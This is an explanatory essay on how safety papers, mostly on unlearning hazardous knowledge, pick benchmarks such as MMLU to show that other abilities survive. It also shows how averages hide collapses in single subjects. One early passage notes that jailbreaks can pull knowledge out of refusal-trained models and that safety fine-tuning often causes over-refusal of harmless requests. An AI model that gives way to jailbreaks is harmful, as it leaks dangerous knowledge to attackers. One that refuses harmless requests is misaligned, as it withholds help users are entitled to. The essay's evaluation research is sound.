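# How to choose the abilities a safety intervention must be shown to preserve

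## What does it mean to show that a safety intervention left other abilities intact?

A safety intervention is a change to a language model, or to its training, that is meant to reduce harm. It can also damage abilities it wasn't meant to affect, since harmful and harmless abilities share the same network. Papers that propose an intervention therefore tend to report both that the harmful behaviour decreased and that the rest of the model still works. The evidence for the second result usually comes from a few benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers.

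In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) assembled 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. They then trained several open chat models to forget the biological and cyber material. On Zephyr-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing yields 25%. The developers also have to show that the model still answers well when a medical student asks how a virus enters a cell, or why a patient's calcium dropped after thyroid surgery. As their main evidence, Li and colleagues reported that accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, went from 58.1% to 57.1%, and that the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, went from 7.33 to 7.10 out of 10. Further argument is needed to conclude from these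 two scores that the model still answers the student's questions well.

### Four kinds of intervention

Safety fine-tuning trains a finished model further on examples of the behaviour its developers want, most often refusing harmful requests. It changes how the model responds but tends to leave the underlying knowledge in place, so an attacker can still extract that knowledge with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the refusals). A common side effect is over-refusal, where the model also refuses harmless requests.

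Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) defines it as eliminating the influence of chosen targets, and the abilities that come with them, while preserving performance on everything else. The cleanest method would be to retrain the model from scratch without the offending data. That is too expensive for a large model, so unlearning mostly means a short period of further training that tries to approximate the same result.

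Pretraining data filtering acts earlier, by removing dangerous documents before training starts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models this way. Their stronger filter removed documents that contained two or more terms from a list of biothreat vocabulary, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. They chose to err on the side of removing too much, so the filter presumably removed some harmless biology too.

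Robustness training is meant to make a safeguard hold when someone attacks it. O'Brien and colleagues describe two methods. In circuit breaking, the developer trains small add-on weights that scramble the model's internal processing of harmful examples and preserve its processing of benign ones. In latent adversarial training, the developer pushes the model's internal state toward the unwanted output during fine-tuning and trains the model to behave well anyway. The categories overlap, since researchers also use circuit breaking to suppress knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues got their best results across attacks by adding circuit breaking to a filtered model.

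### Steering the training and judging the result

Unlearning methods usually build the protection of other abilities into the training objective. Li and colleagues minimise a loss (a number that training pushes down) with two parts:

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

They compute the first part, L_forget, on a forget set, which is data that represents the knowledge to remove. For biology, this was a collection of research papers. Their method, RMU, works on activations, the numbers that each layer of the model computes for a piece of text. L_forget is the squared distance between the model's activations on the forget set at one chosen layer and a fixed random vector, scaled up by a constant. As training reduces that distance, the model's activations on a virology paper become large, meaningless numbers that later layers can hardly use.

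L_retain uses a different set of texts, the retain set, which contains ordinary harmless text. It is the squared distance between the updated model's activations and those of a frozen copy of the original model. The term is zero when both models process the harmless text identically at that layer, and it grows as their activations diverge. The weight α determines how much preserving the model's other abilities counts relative to removing hazardous knowledge. If α is zero, the loss does not penalize changes to the rest of the model, and if α is very large, training changes almost nothing and the hazardous knowledge remains.

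Liu and colleagues give a more general version, with λ in place of α, whose two terms depend on the model's answers instead of its activations. The forget term rewards a chosen reply, such as "I don't know", to prompts about the target. The retain term rewards the ordinary correct reply to everything in the retain set.

A low retain loss shows little more than that the model still handles the retain set as it did before. Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, as their retain set. They had also collected harmless biology and computing text, but left it unused because RMU worked better when the retain text was unlike the forget text. Training on similar text risked restoring what RMU was removing. The objective therefore did not specifically protect the biology that a medical student needs, and Li and colleagues report a large drop in performance on introductory virology.

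A retention test measures, before and after the intervention, abilities that the intervention was not meant to remove. It is separate from the retain set, which is used to steer the training. In this case, the retention tests were MMLU and MT-Bench. Researchers use the two terms loosely. Liu and colleagues, for example, recommend a demanding retention test but call it a "retain set" when they suggest evaluating an unlearned model on material close to the target, such as econometrics after the removal of economics.

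Data filtering has no retain loss and no earlier model to compare with. O'Brien and colleagues therefore had to compare models trained with and without filtering, rather than one model before and after an intervention. This required a second full training run on the unfiltered data, with the same architecture and the same amount of text.

### The common benchmarks

The same few benchmarks come up again and again in retention tests, and they differ most in how the evaluator checks an answer.

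Some tests are multiple choice. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which has 14,079 four-choice test questions in 57 subjects, with at least 100 in each. Students gathered the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. One of these is about which damaged vessel explains a man's low calcium after a thyroid operation, so the medical student's needs are a small part of what MMLU covers. In the standard procedure, the model writes no explanation, and the evaluator takes the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer.

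ARC is a similar but easier benchmark. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) collected 7,787 grade-school science questions and put those that two simple text-matching programs both got wrong into a Challenge set. The test portion of that set has 1,172 questions, according to *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026). GPQA is much harder, with 448 four-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts in the field scored 65%, while skilled outsiders scored 34% after spending over half an hour on average with full access to the web. Many papers use only GPQA's hardest 198 questions, the Diamond subset.

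Other benchmarks have the model produce an answer or code that a program can check. GSM8K, introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), has about 1,000 test problems in school arithmetic. Each takes two to eight steps, and only the final answer counts. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students. Each year it has two papers of 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 (*TeamTR*, 2026). Thirty problems a year is very few, and the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) found that two independent evaluations of the same model on AIME 2025 could differ by 5 to 10 percentage points, even though each was already an average of five attempts. HumanEval, introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), tests programming with 164 hand-written problems. The evaluator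 runs the model's code against an average of 7.7 automatic tests per problem.

Free-form text is harder to score. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, divided equally among eight categories that range from roleplay to coding. A second language model grades the replies. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing safety methods in fine-tuning, has GPT-4o-mini score each reply from 1 to 10 and averages the scores. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. They also found that judges can favour padded answers, and that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials when it graded mathematics with the default prompt. When it was given a reference solution, it did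 so in only 3.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that always replies "No comment" is therefore perfectly truthful, which is why Lin and colleagues also score informativeness. An intervention that makes a model evasive could raise its truthfulness score, and a paper that reports only that score would show an improvement even though users would find the model less helpful.

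### What a score measures

A score is the share of correct answers, or the average grade, on a specific set of questions, asked in a specific format with a specific prompt. Inferring an ability from that score requires an argument. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, warns that when validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

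The format of a test alone can make a model's score a poor measure of its ability. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 could state the rule for the order of operations and still complete (1+1)×2 with 3. Cobbe and colleagues found that a six-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of GSM8K problems when trained to write out its working, but 5.2% when trained to give only the final answer.

Zheng and colleagues report that people strongly prefer chat models to the base models they are made from, yet MMLU cannot effectively distinguish the two. If the test barely detects the gain in usefulness from fine-tuning, there is little reason to expect it to detect the loss of that usefulness.

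Benchmark labels don't help much in deciding what the benchmarks cover. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Rankings from benchmarks with different capability labels, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as rankings from benchmarks with the same label. A paper that reports one benchmark per label may therefore test a narrower range of abilities than it appears to.

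A correlation among these scores across ordinary models gives no assurance that one broad test can stand in for the rest after an intervention. The open models in the sample range from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and a stronger model tends to be better at nearly everything, so their scores would tend to rise together. An intervention aimed at one area of knowledge could lower some scores and not others.

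### The form of the claim

"No important ability was damaged" is a statement about every member of a set. Let A be the set of abilities worth protecting, and let m(a) be the largest acceptable loss on ability a. The claim is then:

for every a in A: score before(a) − score after(a) ≤ m(a)

One clear failure refutes the claim that a safety intervention left other abilities intact. Passing results confirm the claim only for the abilities tested, unless there is reason to think that damage to other abilities would also have shown up in the tests.

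Clumsy training can degrade a whole model, and common benchmarks easily detect that. Li and colleagues tried three rival unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B. One of them, LLMU, lowered MMLU from 58.1% to 44.7% and MT-Bench from 7.33 to 1.00, the bottom of the scale. Even here, one benchmark would have been a poor guide to the other. SCRUB lowered MMLU by about seven points, which looks moderate, but lowered MT-Bench to 1.43. SSD did worse than SCRUB on MMLU, at 40.7%, but scored 5.48 on MT-Bench. With a more precise method, good scores on general benchmarks are less reassuring, because the damage is local by design and the harmless abilities most at risk are the ones closest to the target.

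Anyone who makes a retention claim has therefore chosen what goes into A, whether or not they say so. Liu and colleagues count choosing which abilities to keep as part of the difficulty of unlearning. For the medical student, the list might include physiology, introductory virology and the ability to explain a diagnosis in plain words, and some of that knowledge also has harmful uses. Using MMLU leaves the choice to the people who compiled it in 2020 for a different purpose, which was to find out how much language models had learned in pretraining.

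Researchers who have picked a benchmark must still choose what to measure on it. *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) also uses MMLU to check that general ability survived the removal of hazardous knowledge. Its method leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts a filter of written refusal rules in front of the model, so the paper reports the share of MMLU questions that the filter blocks, which was 3.3% for Qwen3-14B. This is a sensible measure for a filter, because any question that gets through goes to an unchanged model. RMU changes the weights, so the same measure would miss every question that the model still answers but now gets wrong.

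The tolerated loss, m(a), is what statisticians call a margin. Li and colleagues describe the one-point fall on MMLU as "maintaining overall MMLU accuracy", but they treat the fall of 0.23 on MT-Bench as a degradation that calls for better methods. Both readings are defensible, but whether a given drop counts as damage depends on what the model is for. A company that tutors medical students might well choose a different margin.

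## Which retention tests do papers use, and what reasons do they give?

No one appears to have published a count of the benchmarks that safety papers use as retention tests. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, sorting twelve unlearning methods by the kind of test earlier papers applied to each. Seven of the methods had results on WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark. Earlier papers tested other abilities with multiple-choice questions for all seven, but also had the model write its own answers for only three.

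Older studies varied widely in how they tested retention. Liu and colleagues list the utility tests used in about twenty studies, ranging from none, in work by Yu and colleagues (2023) on removing gender and profession bias, to eleven common benchmarks. Some benchmarks have since become customary. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, lists MMLU, TruthfulQA, ARC and HellaSwag (choosing the sensible ending to an everyday description) as benchmarks that earlier work commonly uses. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) also gives MMLU as its example of a common measure of preserved utility.

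The table below compares sixteen papers that describe their retention tests. The papers came from searches on unlearning and safety fine-tuning and are not a random sample. Fifteen concern unlearning, and fourteen date from 2025 or 2026. All but two use MMLU.

### The reasons papers give

Papers often justify a retention test by pointing out that other researchers use it. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025), which tries to predict the side effects of unlearning, describes MMLU as "commonly employed to assess general capabilities". *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) uses four "widely-adopted benchmarks". *Learning What to Forget* (2026) takes three measures from an earlier paper by Singh and colleagues: MMLU, the repetitiveness of the model's text, and how often a judge prefers its answers to those of the original model. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues,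 2025) follows the conventions of OpenUnlearning, a shared toolkit. Reusing a test lets readers compare a new method with older ones, but it gives no reason to think the test would detect the damage a particular intervention is likely to do.

Ready-made code probably also affects which tests researchers choose, though this is mostly an inference. An evaluation harness is a program that runs many benchmarks with fixed prompts and scoring rules. Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *To Forget or Not?*, ran all their general tests in the most widely used harness "for fair comparisons". *Learning What to Forget* and *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) also ran MMLU in it, but neither gives convenience as a reason for choosing MMLU.

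Papers sometimes cite computing time as a reason to run fewer tests. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *UnlearningSoup* that evaluating every measure during training can be slow. In their timings on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the full set of measures for TOFU, an unlearning benchmark about invented authors, took 2.67 minutes, while a single measure took 0.05 minutes. That difference adds up in a search over hundreds of candidate models. It is a weaker reason to narrow the final test, because one training run with NPO, a common unlearning method, took 20.48 minutes, nearly eight times as long as the full evaluation.

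Two other papers used reduced forms of MMLU, most likely to save time. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) used tinyMMLU, a much smaller version of MMLU, to search through training settings, and ran the full MMLU only on the best three. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) measured retention on 40% of MMLU and gave no reason, but they were running four copies of each method, each against several attacks, so they probably wanted to save time. Forty percent of MMLU is still about 5,600 questions, but if the sample was proportional, the smallest subjects had only about 40 questions each.

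Other papers choose tests for the abilities they cover. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) names the ability each of its five benchmarks tests, such as scientific reasoning for ARC and commonsense completion for HellaSwag. Fan and colleagues added GSM8K and IFEval, a test of following instructions that a program can check, because multiple-choice scores cannot show whether a model still writes usable answers. This matters because some unlearning methods are known to leave a model producing strings of nonsense.

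Retention tests can be chosen for their coverage without considering what the intervention targets. The list in *Where, What, and How to Forget* would suit a model that had forgotten virology as well as one that had forgotten a novel. Tian and colleagues went further and wrote retention questions about the same people and books that their models had to partly forget. They used copyright and privacy law to decide what a model should forget and what it should keep. For example, it should forget where an author lives but still be able to name the author's best-known book. In their benchmark, KnowUnDo, 1,113 of the 1,590 questions on 30 copyrighted books and 549 of the 1,059 questions on 60 invented authors cover knowledge to keep.

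What an intervention targets can also lead researchers to remove questions from a retention test. When Doshi and Stickland (2024) trained models to forget all of biology in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, they left ten subjects out of their MMLU average, including anatomy, nutrition and professional medicine. This makes sense when all of biology is the target, but after an intervention aimed only at bioweapons, the same exclusion would discard the subjects most at risk of accidental damage.

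Several papers say what a test measures without explaining why they chose it over others. Pan and Wang call MMLU a "general-capability reference" in *ICCU* and use it to represent general reasoning and knowledge in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026). By contrast, *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) explains that it added MMLU because MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning news articles and books, has no measure of general ability.

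The two papers that do not use MMLU are *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) and Asif and Amiri's *RefusalGuard* (2026). *Open-MMUnlearning* studies models that take images as well as text, and uses seven vision-language benchmarks. *RefusalGuard* tries to keep a model's refusals intact while a user fine-tunes it for a new task. It uses GSM8K, ARC and OpenOrca (a set of general instructions) to test whether the safeguard interferes with useful performance.

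In the table, a dash means that the paper's description of its tests includes nothing of that kind. "Scores by subject" refers to results for parts of MMLU.

| Paper | Intervention | Retention tests | Reason for the choice | Loss tolerated in advance | Scores by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Where, What, and How to Forget* | Unlearning | MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, WikiText-2 | Stated: covers five abilities | — | — |
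| *Open-MMUnlearning* | Unlearning, images and text | Seven vision-language benchmarks | Inferred: common tests for such models | — | — |
| *Crossing the Margin Cliff* | Unlearning | MMLU | Inferred: ready-made code | — | — |
| *Learning What to Forget* | Unlearning | MMLU, repetitiveness, win rate | Stated: follows an earlier paper; MMLU tracks broad knowledge | Any fall in MMLU counts as damage | — |
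| Pan and Wang, *ICCU* | Refusal rules | MMLU | Stated: "general-capability reference" | — | — |
| Pan and Wang, multi-turn study | Unlearning | MMLU | Stated: general reasoning and knowledge | — | — |
| Asif and Amiri | Safety-preserving fine-tuning | GSM8K, OpenOrca, ARC | Inferred: resemble the tasks users train for | — | — |
| Fan and colleagues | Unlearning | MMLU, MathQA, TruthfulQA, IFEval, GSM8K | Stated: adds written answers to multiple choice | — | — |
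| *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* | Unlearning | tinyMMLU, then MMLU; GSM8K, TriviaQA | Inferred: cost of a large search | — | — |
| *Reviving Your MNEME* | Unlearning and fine-tuning | MMLU | Stated: common use | — | Yes |
| *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* | Unlearning | TOFU's own measures; MMLU for MUSE | Stated: MUSE lacks a general measure | — | — |
| *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* | Unlearning | MMLU, TruthfulQA, text comprehension, AlpacaEval | Stated: wide use, plus a role for each | — | — |
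| Lee and colleagues | Unlearning and distillation | 40% of MMLU | Inferred: cost | — | — |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | Unlearning | Utility scores of TOFU and MUSE; MMLU for WMDP | Stated for TOFU: follows a shared toolkit | — | — |
| Tian and colleagues | Unlearning | Own retention questions; MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, SIQA, RACE | Stated: law; coverage; fair comparison | — | — |
| Doshi and Stickland | Unlearning | MMLU, MT-Bench, perplexity | Stated: MT-Bench tests instruction-following | MMLU above 50%, MT-Bench above 5 | One broad group |

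The two right-hand columns are almost empty. Only Doshi and Stickland set numerical limits before choosing their models. *Learning What to Forget* instead judges by the direction of change, counting a score at or above the original as preserved and a drop as damage. Taken literally, this rule allows no loss, not even the small losses that chance alone would produce.

More often, papers state the size of an acceptable loss alongside their results. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* describes MMLU as "essentially intact" after unlearning because nearly every method stayed within two points of the original model's score. The exception, RSNPO, lowered an eight-billion-parameter model's score from 67.0% to 55.3%. The paper's own additional training step also made some models collapse, so it presents MMLU as a "capability check with named exceptions". Naming the failures is good practice because it shows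 readers which combinations of model and method failed.

### Using retention tests to select models

Unlearning researchers usually produce many candidate models, because they try different settings and save checkpoints (copies of the model) during training. They often use retention tests to help choose which candidate to report.

Doshi and Stickland evaluated checkpoints until they found one that scored below 20% on the questions about the removed knowledge, above 50% on MMLU, and above 5 out of 10 on MT-Bench. They considered this "a reasonable trade-off". They needed roughly ten training runs for each combination of dataset, method and model.

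These limits allow a large loss. Unlearning with LLMU on WMDP lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 65.1% to 51.2% on MMLU and from 8.07 to 5.17 on MT-Bench, and the model still qualified. Because the floor is fixed, the allowed loss also depends on a model's starting score. This Llama model could lose 15 points on MMLU, but Zephyr-7B, which started at 58.1% in the original WMDP experiments, could lose only about eight.

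Doshi and Stickland also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting real text, but they did not use it for selection. Zephyr's perplexity on ordinary web pages was 7.90 before unlearning and 2.13 billion after LLMU had removed biology. This means the probability the model typically gave to the actual next word or word fragment fell from roughly one in eight to one in two billion. The same model had passed the checks on both MMLU and MT-Bench.

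A score is weaker evidence that a model kept its abilities if it was also used to choose that model. Doshi and Stickland found that performance varied significantly between checkpoints trained with identical settings, so a researcher who keeps the first checkpoint to clear a threshold will sometimes keep one that scored well on those questions by chance. The search also doesn't select for abilities outside the test. A separate test for the final model would address both problems. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* partly does this by switching from tinyMMLU to the full MMLU after its search, but it uses GSM8K and TriviaQA both to choose the settings and to report the result.

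Lee and colleagues used their MMLU subset to choose a teacher model. Their method first unlearns, then partly scrambles the model's weights and trains the damaged model to imitate the unlearned one, the teacher. They picked three unlearning settings with different trade-offs between forgetting and retention, and took the teacher from the setting with the highest retention score. The final models still scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average. They suspect that the imitation stage was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

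Other researchers select on a single number that combines forgetting and retention. Yang and colleagues use a deviation score, where lower is better:

DS = 100 × √(F² + (1 − R)²)

F is the model's score on the material it should forget and R its score on the material it should keep, both between 0 and 1. A model with F = 0.10 and R = 0.90 has a deviation of 14.1. A model with F = 0 and R = 0.86 has a deviation of 14.0, so it ranks better despite retaining less. The formula lets extra forgetting offset lost ability and sets no minimum for R, so R can fall below what a user could accept.

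Published rankings can also put a method first when it preserves less utility than a competitor. Li, Wang and colleagues rank methods on TOFU by the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, an average that a low value pulls down sharply. When a one-billion-parameter Llama model had to forget a tenth of the authors in TOFU, their best method scored 0.61 overall and an older method, SimNPO, scored 0.47. Utility started at 0.71 and fell to 0.63 with the best method but only to 0.70 with SimNPO. The best method ranked higher because it forgot much more. This is a fair way to compare unlearning methods, but first place does not show that the model's other abilities survived.

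### What each unlearning benchmark counts as utility

The main unlearning benchmarks come with their own definitions of utility, and a paper tends to inherit the definition along with the benchmark.

TOFU measures whether a model that has forgotten some invented authors can still answer questions about the other invented authors, real authors and general facts. OpenUnlearning combines TOFU's utility score with a measure of fluency. MUSE tests knowledge of its retain set, the texts the model was meant to keep. RWKU, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2024 for removing knowledge of 200 famous people, tests knowledge closely related to each person as well as general ability, reasoning, truthfulness, factual recall and fluency. Papers that use WMDP usually measure retention with MMLU, sometimes adding MT-Bench.

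"Utility preserved" can therefore mean that a model remembers particular news articles, or that it passes a broad exam. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* shows how much these can differ. When it added MMLU to MUSE, its proposed method scored highest of the four listed, but with only 26%, about the rate of guessing. Even the top method showed almost no sign of the knowledge that MMLU tests.

The benchmarks also differ in their starting model. TOFU asks about fictional authors, so researchers must first fine-tune a model on their biographies, and MUSE requires a similar step. Fan and colleagues found that this fine-tuning alone substantially lowered IFEval scores, a loss that is left out when the comparison starts from the fine-tuned model. Partly for this reason, they preferred WMDP, which targets knowledge the model already has.

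*Open-MMUnlearning* reports two reference models, one fine-tuned on all the data and one that was never trained on the data to be forgotten. On GQA, a test of questions about images, the first scored 52 and the second 44. After unlearning with RMU, a model scored 52, which is no loss from the first reference but eight points above the second. A claim that an intervention left abilities intact should be based on a comparison with the model that people would otherwise have used.

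### For and against a standard suite

Papers follow so many conventions that there is a good case for a standard suite of tests. If every paper ran the same tests with the same prompts, readers could compare methods directly. The code already exists, so this would take little extra work. A standard suite would also make it harder to pick flattering tests. A researcher who can choose among dozens of benchmarks can leave out the two on which the model did badly without readers knowing, but the omission would be obvious if those two were on a standard list. Liu and colleagues see a "pressing need" for a standardized way to evaluate unlearning.

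They also explain why a fixed list cannot be enough. They say earlier work often failed to define the boundary between what a model should forget and what it should remember. That boundary is hard to draw because it depends on when one fact implies another, and because some harmless questions are very close to the target. The difficult cases change with each target, so a suite written in advance can include a few by luck but will mostly test knowledge that the intervention was never likely to affect. For this reason, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says a credible suite should check retained knowledge related to the target.

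Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, object to arbitrary experimental settings. They study how much safety a model loses when someone fine-tunes it for a harmless task, which is the reverse of a retention test. They compare SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, two well-known methods for preventing that loss. The papers on the two methods differ in the model layers modified, the training settings, the harmful questions and the judges. These differences make it hard to tell which method works better, which is a reason for some standardization.

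Their remedy, however, is to start from what the model is being trained to do. They fine-tuned four models on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics, and used accuracy on the task to decide which settings and checkpoints were realistic. Safety generally got worse during the first two passes through the training data and then improved, while accuracy was usually highest at the end. An experimenter who stopped after one pass would therefore have reported more harm than a user would see after training the model to do the task well.

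They also found that a standard measure can fail without warning. Models they trained to answer with a single letter or a yes or no began to answer safety questions the same way. A widely used automatic judge, built to assess other kinds of replies, labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe, so a loss of ability looked like a loss of safety.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues did not study retention tests, but their argument applies by analogy. MMLU is an arbitrary setting in their sense when a paper uses it only because other papers do, but not when the developers can say which use of the model it represents and what score that use requires. A shared suite would still be worth running on a tutor for medical students, because it would show how the intervention compares with competing interventions, but the developers would have to add their own questions to find out whether the tutor still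 works.

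## How can an average hold steady while one skill collapses?

Papers that use MMLU as a retention test usually report one number for all 57 subjects. Pan and Wang, for example, pool the questions from every subject. The fewer of those questions cover a subject, the less damage to that subject lowers the total.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose a benchmark has N questions, of which n_s belong to subject s. If accuracy on that subject changes by Δ_s percentage points, the change in the total is:

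Δ_total = sum over all subjects of (n_s / N) × Δ_s

The fraction n_s / N is the subject's share of the questions. If a subject has 1% of the questions, a drop in its score lowers the average by only a hundredth as much, and a small gain in a larger subject can offset that.

MMLU has far more questions on some subjects than on others. EvalScope's *MMLU* page, part of the documentation for an evaluation toolkit, lists 14,042 test questions. Professional law has 1,534 of them (10.9%), virology has 166 (1.2%) and computer security has 100 (0.7%). A 20-point drop in law would therefore lower the average across all questions by 2.2 points, while the same drop in virology would lower it by 0.24.

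These shares have little to do with what a user needs. The medical student from the earlier example would care most about anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, medical genetics, professional medicine and virology. Those six subjects together have 1,111 questions, fewer than law alone.

Some evaluators average the 57 subject scores instead, so each subject counts for 1/57, or 1.75%. Virology then counts for somewhat more and law for much less, but no single subject can change the average much.

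### Virology and computer security in the WMDP experiments

The WMDP paper shows how far one skill can fall while the average barely changes. Its first version used an unlearning method called CUT, which pushed the model's activations on hazardous text in a direction meant to resemble a novice's. Li and colleagues later found that CUT worked because it made the activations larger, whatever the direction, so they replaced it with a simpler method called RMU.

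CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score from 58.5% to 57.0%. Its virology score fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Virology makes up 166 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, so this 29.5-point loss lowers the total by 0.35 points, or by 0.52 if all 57 subjects count equally. Computer security fell from 63% to 50%, which lowers the total by 0.09 points, or 0.23 with equal weights.

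The table shows these results alongside those for RMU in version 7 of the paper, which also covers two larger open models. The effects on the total are calculated from the question counts.

| Model, method and version | All of MMLU (%) | Virology (%) | Effect on total (points) | Computer security (%) | Effect on total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CUT, first version | 58.5 → 57.0 | 52.4 → 22.9 | −0.35 | 63 → 50 | −0.09 |
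| Zephyr-7B, RMU, version 7 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | −0.31 | 65 → 45 | −0.14 |
| Yi-34B, RMU, version 7 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | −0.41 | 84 → 46 | −0.27 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU, version 7 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | −0.19 | 80 → 58 | −0.16 |

Yi-34B lost 38 points in computer security and 35 in virology, yet its MMLU total fell by only two. Zephyr-7B's virology score fell almost to chance, but even a full drop from 52.4% to chance would lower its total by just 0.32 points. A developer who tolerates a one-point fall in MMLU would accept a model in which three subjects of that size and starting score had dropped to chance.

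The average also doesn't show whether the damage spread further. For Zephyr-7B with RMU, Li and colleagues also report that college biology fell from 68.1% to 63.2% and college computer science from 50% to 49%. If subjects are weighted by question count, these two plus virology and computer security account for about half of the one-point fall in MMLU, so the other 53 subjects must have lost around half a point on average. If subjects are weighted equally, the same four account for 0.92 points, and the other 53 would have barely changed. A reader who doesn't know how the evaluator computed the average can't tell which is true.

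Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU "unlearns too much", because it removes introductory virology and computer security along with the hazardous material. They attribute this to the Wikitext retain set, which does not specify exactly which knowledge to keep. The explanation is plausible, though RMU had worked less well with retain text closer to the target. They released their biology and computing texts hoping later methods could use them better.

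A reader could find the loss of virology because the paper gave results by subject. Another paper, *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), describes a method that suppresses knowledge by redirecting a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. On Zephyr-7B, the method lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 58.90% to 58.05%. The MMLU drop is equivalent to about 119 questions. Since MMLU has only 100 questions on computer security, that drop could occur whether the model lost all of its correct answers on that subject or none of them.

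### The same problem in compressed image models

Researchers encountered this problem in image recognition before anyone applied unlearning to chat models. Pruning makes a neural network smaller by setting a chosen fraction of its weights to zero, often with little loss of accuracy. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) examined whether that loss was equal across all kinds of image.

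Two networks trained in the same way differ somewhat by chance, so the researchers trained 30 networks at each level of pruning. Their largest experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each class, they measured the gap between accuracy on that class and the model's overall accuracy, then tested whether pruning had changed the gap.

Removing 70% of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 76.68% to 75.02%, but accuracy on 372 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were much larger than the gains. Removing 90% lowered overall accuracy to 72.60% and raised the number of affected classes to 637.

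The smaller counts in the study are weaker evidence. Hooker and colleagues counted a class as affected if its p-value was 0.05 or less, a threshold that about 50 of 1,000 classes would meet by chance. Their count of 68 classes after 30% pruning is not far above 50, while their count of 372 is far above it.

On some images, the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differed from the most common answer among the 30 unpruned ones. After 70% pruning, this happened on 3,073 images, about 6% of the test set. These images tended to be hard even for the unpruned networks, which classified about 40% of a sample of them correctly, compared with 77% of the whole test set.

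Not all of this disagreement reflects lost ability. When 85 people examined a sample of 1,230 images, they judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images, compared with 9% of the others. More than half of the affected images showed several objects, any of which might have been a reasonable answer. Some of the disagreement is probably also noise. Storing the weights at half the usual precision left accuracy almost unchanged at 76.65%, but still affected 2,019 images.

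### Rare diseases

In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026), Khalid, Saleem and colleagues studied which classes are most at risk from pruning when some are much rarer than others. They pruned networks that identify diseases in chest X-rays and types of skin lesion in photographs. Both datasets are long-tailed, meaning that a few common conditions supply most of the images. The X-ray training set has 44,625 images with no disease finding but only 88 of pneumomediastinum, in which air leaks into the space between the lungs.

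They tried four ways of choosing which weights to remove, on two network designs, removing up to 95% of the weights in steps of five percentage points. They ran each combination three times. For each condition they calculated average precision, which measures how well a network ranks images that show the condition above those that do not.

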